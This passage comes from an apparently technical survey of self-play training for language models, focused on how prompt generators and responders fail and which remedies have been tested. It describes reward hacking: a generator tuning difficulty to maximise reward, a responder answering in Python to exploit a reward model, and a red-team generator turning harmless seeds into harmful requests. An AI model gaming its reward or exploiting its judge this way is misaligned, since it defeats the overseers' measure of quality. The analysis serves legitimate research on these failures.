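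Wei and colleagues refer to theoretical strategies by which the bug-writer can maximise its reward, and one is easy to construct from the formula. If the solver's success rate falls steadily as the bug-writer deletes more functions, the bug-writer can delete just enough to keep the rate near 26%, and delete more as the solver improves. This is a dominant strategy: no other does better, whatever the solver's ability. The reward has no term for variety, so the bug-writer can earn the maximum while writing the same kind of bug throughout training.

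The same argument applies to any generator whose reward depends only on the responder's success rate or average score. In preference training, the setting might be the number of constraints in an instruction, the length of the answer it asks for or the obscurity of the topic. R-Zero looks like an example, since Yu and colleagues found that its questions became harder mainly because they became longer. The argument is weaker for eva, which has no trained generator, although its fixed instructions to make prompts more complex push in a similar direction. It is also weaker when the reward depends on how much the answers differ, because a single setting may not control that as easily.

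However, a strategy that is optimal in theory may be hard to learn. When Wei and colleagues removed the success rate from the bug-writer's reward, leaving only a reward for valid bugs, the trained model did almost as well. They suggest that a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy for the generator to learn much from. With eight attempts, for example, the expected reward stays between 0.31 and 0.37 for any true success rate from 20% to 35%. A signal this weak may not push the generator strongly towards one setting either.

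Self-play can also drift away from human language, because a reward based on the responder's success rate favors difficult text, whether or not a person would write it. Wei and colleagues avoid much of this problem by specifying each bug with tests that the repair must pass, rather than with a generated description, because they have no reliable automatic way to judge the quality of descriptions. The trained model still improved by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks whose tasks include written descriptions.

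Preference training can't avoid the problem in this way, because the prompts are ordinary language and there are no tests to pass. A KL penalty keeps the generator close to a model that learned from human text, but a weak penalty allows considerable drift. Wei and colleagues also argue that self-play without outside material can't teach a model anything beyond its existing knowledge and the rules of its environment. They compare it to a person who learns programming only by experimenting with Python, who could master the language without learning what real software projects contain. Similarly, a generator that writes prompts from nothing can train without learning what users ask, which may be why Language Self-Play did worse on the Koala queries.

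## Prompts that become meaningless, unanswerable or exploit the judge

A prompt generator can write a different prompt every time and still produce poor training material. Its prompts may be gibberish or have no possible answer. They may also let the responder score well by exploiting a flaw in the judge, lose the intent of the original request, or all sound like exam questions. Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these failures but have tested only a few by training with and without them.

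### Nonsense and impossible requests

In some runs of Language Self-Play, where one model both writes and answers the prompts, Kuba and colleagues found that play "would degenerate into an adversarial nonsense". They don't say how many runs degenerated or how soon, and they give no example of a nonsensical prompt. Their only example is of the responder, which began to answer most prompts in Python code.

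Kuba and colleagues print three prompts, all fluent, as ordinary examples of the generator's work. After 500 iterations, the generator asked how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in student-led projects. After 1,000, it requested a working submarine that dives to 100 metres on one 12-litre scuba tank. After 1,500, it requested a new programming language, part Python and part Haskell, with a compiler, in under 1,000 characters. The submarine request breaks the generator's own instructions, which forbid tasks that a language model can't carry out. Both later prompts also refer to steps or instructions that they don't contain.

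The responder learns little from such requests. It warned that the submarine might be impossible and then designed one anyway, claiming that the pressure at 100 metres is about 1,000 times that at the surface (it is about 11 times). For the programming language, it wrote a few lines of code that label expressions but can't compile anything. Training would reward one design for an imaginary submarine over another. Three prompts are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the theory's prediction that a zero-sum reward favours impossible requests.

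Kuba and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping the generator from writing meaningless strings. Under this penalty, the generator's best policy weights the starting model's probability for each prompt by $\exp(R/\beta)$, where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives each token of a fluent 40-token prompt a probability of 0.3, and each token of a garbled prompt of the same length a probability of 0.001. The log probabilities of the two prompts then differ by about 228. The generator will write the garbled prompt as often as the fluent one only if the garbled prompt's reward is $228\beta$ higher, which is 23 points if $\beta$ is 0.1 but only 2.3 points if $\beta$ is 0.01.

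A KL penalty can keep the generator's prompts close to normal language, but the generator can still write impossible tasks in normal language. The submarine request, for example, is ordinary English, so the penalty hardly affects it. Kuba and colleagues report no run without the penalty, so the case for it rests on their remark and the argument that it keeps prompts close to normal language.

Their other remedy is to add the seven-point quality score from a frozen copy of the starting model to the reward model's score, without rescaling either. If the reward model's scores for different prompts range over 30 points, a seven-point score can do little to steer the generator. They report that this remedy let them continue self-play "effectively, indefinitely", but they don't say how long the runs lasted or how many prompts were meaningless.

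The zero-sum version of Language Self-Play keeps the KL penalty but drops the quality score, so comparing it with the full version isolates the effect of the score. The full version led by 0.5 points in one comparison and 3.1 in the other, which is modest evidence that the score improves the responder. Kuba and colleagues don't report whether these zero-sum runs degenerated, so the results don't show whether the score prevents nonsense. The comparisons also used a different reward model from the runs that produced the Python answers.

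### Answers that exploit the judge

The Python answers appeared when Kuba and colleagues used a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant, which gave Python answers high scores even for questions unrelated to programming. They report in a footnote that higher rewards from this model did not lead to higher AlpacaEval scores for any method they tried. If this includes their ordinary training on Alpaca data, the reward model was a poor guide whether or not a model wrote the prompts.

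A zero-sum generator may help correct an exploit like this. When Python answers get high scores, the generator's reward falls, so it moves towards prompts where the trick fails, if there are any. But the same reward favours prompts where the judge underrates good answers. If the reward model marks down correct answers in Welsh, for example, Welsh prompts will look difficult and the generator will write more of them.

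eva has a related problem, because Ye and colleagues keep the reward model fixed while the prompts move away from the data it learned from. If its errors are larger on unfamiliar prompts, the gaps between best and worst scores, which eva uses to choose prompts, will be wider there too.

Suppose the responder writes six equally good answers to an unfamiliar prompt, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will exceed the lowest by about 5.1 points on average. For a familiar prompt, suppose the answers' true quality and the reward model's errors each have a standard deviation of 1 point. The average gap is then about 3.6 points, so eva would choose the unfamiliar prompt about 40% more often, even though its preferred and rejected answers would differ only by the reward model's errors. Rewriting that prompt could then produce more prompts whose answers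 the reward model scores badly.

The simplest response is to use a stronger reward model. Kuba and colleagues switched to Skywork-Reward-V2 and call it "very reliable", but they report no results for the old one. Ye and colleagues found that a larger reward model changed the scores of eva with DPO by less than a point, but they didn't measure whether either reward model became less accurate as the prompts evolved. The best data come from Self-RedTeam, where switching to a newer classifier as the judge improved most of the safety measures. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* reports an average relative gain of 4.0% over three runs. The share of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered fell from 96.0% to 94.9%.

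Another option is to combine several judges. Averaging two judges' scores cuts the error by about 30% if their errors are independent and of the same size, but it doesn't remove a bias they share, such as a preference for long answers. Ye and colleagues tried four reward models, but only one at a time.

The quality score in Language Self-Play acts as a second judge, since a frozen model should give a low mark to a Python script that doesn't answer the question. But the script can still win because this score is added to the reward model's score. Suppose the reward model gives a helpful answer 4 points and the script 12, while the frozen model gives them 7 and 1. The script wins 13 to 11. Quality scores can differ by at most seven points, so they can't offset a larger error by the reward model. Requiring a minimum quality score before an answer earns any reward would be stricter.

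Retraining the judge deals with the drift more directly, because the judge can learn from comparisons on the generator's current prompts. Ye and colleagues suggest this but didn't try it. In two pairs of runs, J-Zero's trained judge led to better responders than a frozen one. Correct labels are hard to get, however. People can provide them, but this brings back some of the cost that self-play was supposed to remove, and J-Zero's automatic labels were barely better than chance at first. A developer could reasonably start with the best available reward model, then have people label a sample of the generated prompts each round. If the reward model agrees with people less often than before, it needs retraining.

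### Rewrites that lose the seed's intent

In safety training, a rewrite can be fluent, answerable and varied but still turn a harmless seed request into a harmful one. Self-RedTeam discourages this with a faithfulness reward. The generator gains a fixed amount when the safety classifier labels the rewrite the same as the seed, and loses that amount when the labels differ.

Against a frozen responder, this wasn't enough, and only about 60% of the rewrites kept the seed's intent, probably because the generator could earn more by breaking the rule. Suppose the harmfulness and refusal rewards are both 1, as in the earlier illustration, and the faithfulness reward is also 1. Suppose too that the frozen responder refuses only 2% of harmless requests that look dangerous, but gives harmful answers to 80% of disguised harmful requests and refuses the rest.

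| What the generator does with a harmless seed | Average game reward | Faithfulness reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it harmless, frozen responder | −1.96 | +1 | −0.96 |
| Makes it harmful, frozen responder | +1.20 | −1 | +0.20 |
| Keeps it harmless, trained responder | −1.96 | +1 | −0.96 |
| Makes it harmful, trained responder | −1.60 | −1 | −2.60 |

The last two rows assume that the responder has learned to refuse 90% of the harmful rewrites, so the generator no longer benefits from turning harmless seeds into harmful ones. In this example, a faithfulness reward of about 0.2 is enough with the trained responder, but about 1.6 is needed with the frozen one. This would explain why the paper reports a marked drop in faithfulness only for the generator that faced a frozen responder.

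If half the seeds were harmless and the generator kept the intent of every harmful one, an intent-preservation rate of 60% means it turned four in five harmless seeds into harmful requests. Self-RedTeam gives the responder half of the seeds without rewriting them, so if a responder trained on these prompts, about 70% of its prompts would be harmful instead of 50%. A responder that refused everything would then average 1.4 out of a possible 2, compared with 1.0 on a balanced mix. Losing the seeds' intent therefore weakens the protection against over-refusal.

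Self-RedTeam grades each answer according to the classifier's label for the rewritten prompt. In AdvGame, the seed's label sets the defender's goal, so if a harmless seed were rewritten into a harmful request, the defender would be rewarded for complying. AdvGame's filter for unfaithful rewrites prevents this. The filter is stricter than a penalty, because a penalized rewrite can still earn the generator a net reward if the attack is successful enough.

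The ablations in the Self-RedTeam paper cover which roles the model trains in, private reasoning and the supervised loss, but not the faithfulness reward.

### Prompts in one tidy style

Kuba and colleagues suspect that Language Self-Play did poorly on the Koala chatbot queries because the generator's prompts have an orderly style. They point to the sample prompts and to the instructions for the quality score, which award a point if the prompt is "clear, specific, and well-structured". The quality score is meant to prevent nonsense, but it probably also narrows the style of the prompts. A real user might write "cv for bar job, no experience, help", which would lose that point although a good assistant should handle it.

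The generator's instructions allow prompts that are "simply noisy", but the quality score lowers their reward. One possible fix is to drop the point for good structure and score only whether the task is identifiable. Kuba and colleagues leave more varied queries to future work, and their explanation for the Koala result is untested. The zero-sum version has no quality score, so comparing the style of its prompts with the full version's would be an easy way to test that explanation.

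Style can also change because it affects the reward, as when R-Zero's questions grew longer. Yu and colleagues measured the questions' difficulty by how often Qwen3-8B-Base got them wrong, using reference answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error rate rose for both R-Zero and R-Few, but R-Few's questions did not grow longer, so a generator can make questions harder without making them longer. For chatbot training, the equivalent of R-Few's human examples would be real user requests, including messy ones.

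### Questions grounded in documents or known answers

A generator can't easily write an unanswerable question if it starts from a known answer. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train a model that answers factual questions with a search engine. The same model is both generator and responder. As the generator, it receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches for related documents and writes a question that leads to that answer. Simple rules reject questions that are very short, contain the answer or were written without searching.

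The model must then answer the question using only the documents that the generator found. If it can't, the system discards the question. The questions that pass go to the responder, which makes several attempts with the search engine, and the generator's reward is the share of attempts that fail. A zero-sum reward like this favours impossible questions, but the check removes many of them. Lu and colleagues found it inefficient to train the model to pass the check and win the game at the same time, so they use the check only as a filter.

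They also mix unrelated documents into the check. Suppose the generator is given five biographies and produces the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The question has a clear answer among those five people, but a responder searching the whole collection cannot determine which five it refers to. The unrelated documents may include other people, which makes such a question less likely to pass the check.

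The ablation used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The scores are average accuracy on three tests of general factual questions and four tests whose questions need several steps.

| Training | General questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| Self-play without the check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| With the check, no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| With the check, 1 unrelated document | 58.5 | 36.9 |
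| With the check, 4 unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| With the check, 7 unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Self-play barely improved the model without the check. With the check, accuracy on general questions rose by about ten points, whatever the number of unrelated documents, which is the clearest evidence for any of the remedies. The benefit on multi-step questions is much less certain. Only the version with four documents did clearly better than no check, and one or seven documents gave worse results than none. Part of the four-document version's lead is probably luck, because the standard error of these averages is about 1.4 points and Lu and colleagues chose four documents because that number gave the best benchmark results.

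Even with the check, the generator still needs to learn. The average over all seven tests rose from 41.5 to 44.2 when only the responder trained, and to 49.5 when both roles trained. The responder soon solved about 90% of the fixed generator's questions. Lu and colleagues' method still relies on existing collections of questions because the known answers come from public training sets, although they describe it as needing no supervision.

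WIST and SPICE ground their questions in documents in a simpler way. The generator reads a document and writes a question with its answer, and the responder must answer without the document. SPICE uses a curated collection and WIST searches the web. In WIST, the generator's reward for a valid question is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p)-0.25\big)^2}{0.02}\right),$$

where $p$ is the share of the responder's answers that match the generator's. The reward is 1 when half the answers match and about 0.04 when none do. A question with a wrong reference answer, or one that makes no sense without the document, therefore earns almost nothing unless the responder sometimes happens to give the same answer.

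Li and colleagues, who developed WIST, compared it and SPICE with R-Zero, which uses no documents. Across five models, SPICE's average score on eleven mathematics and reasoning tests was 0.5 to 2.7 points higher than R-Zero's, and WIST's was 1.2 to 2.5 points higher. The gains varied more in medicine. With Qwen3-8B-Base, R-Zero scored 45.1% on medical exam questions, SPICE 53.1% and WIST 55.0%, but with the 4-billion-parameter version, all three scored within a point of each other.

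These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the documents. R-Zero also used a different reward formula and training algorithm, and Li and colleagues had to write their own version of SPICE because its developers hadn't released the code. Yu and colleagues, using SPICE's published figures, reported that SPICE scored 3.2 and 1.7 points higher than R-Zero for two Qwen models. The WIST ablation that concerns the documents tested how carefully to clean them, and replacing the full filtering process with basic removal of web-page code lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.7 points.

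Open-ended preference training rarely allows this kind of grounding. No document contains the correct cover letter for a particular applicant or the right way to comfort a friend, and two very different answers may be equally good. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit even in law and medicine, where several answers may be acceptable. A document can supply facts for checking an answer. In SCOPE, for example, the judge turns a Wikipedia article into a list of criteria. But the judge still decides which facts matter, and those facts don't determine whether the answer is helpful, tactful or the right length.

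Documents also don't show what users ask for. An encyclopedia article on bread explains fermentation, while a user wants to know why today's loaf didn't rise. Questions written from articles can therefore be answerable and accurate but differ from real requests.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

| Failure | Remedy | Tested by ablation? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningless prompts | KL penalty on the generator (Language Self-Play) | No |
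| Nonsense and low-quality exchanges | Quality score from a frozen model (Language Self-Play) | Yes, for win rates only; the gain was 0.5 points in one comparison and 3.1 in the other |
| Impossible factual questions | Check that the model can answer from the generator's documents (Search Self-play) | Yes; about ten points on general questions, unclear on multi-step ones |
| Questions that depend on hidden documents | Unrelated documents added to the check (Search Self-play) | Yes, but with inconsistent results |
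| Judge exploitation | Stronger judge (Language Self-Play, eva, Self-RedTeam) | Partly; eva and Self-RedTeam report results with different judges, but Language Self-Play gives no figures for the Python exploit |
| Judge exploitation | Several judges | No, except for the quality score |
| Judge exploitation as prompts change | Retraining the judge (J-Zero) | Yes, in two pairs of runs |
| Loss of the seed's intent | Faithfulness reward (Self-RedTeam) | No |
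| Orderly, structured style | More varied queries (suggested for Language Self-Play) | No |
| Questions that grow longer | Human examples (R-Few) | No; only a comparison of whole methods |
| Questions without a reliable answer | Questions written from documents (SPICE, WIST) | No for the documents themselves; yes for cleaning them |
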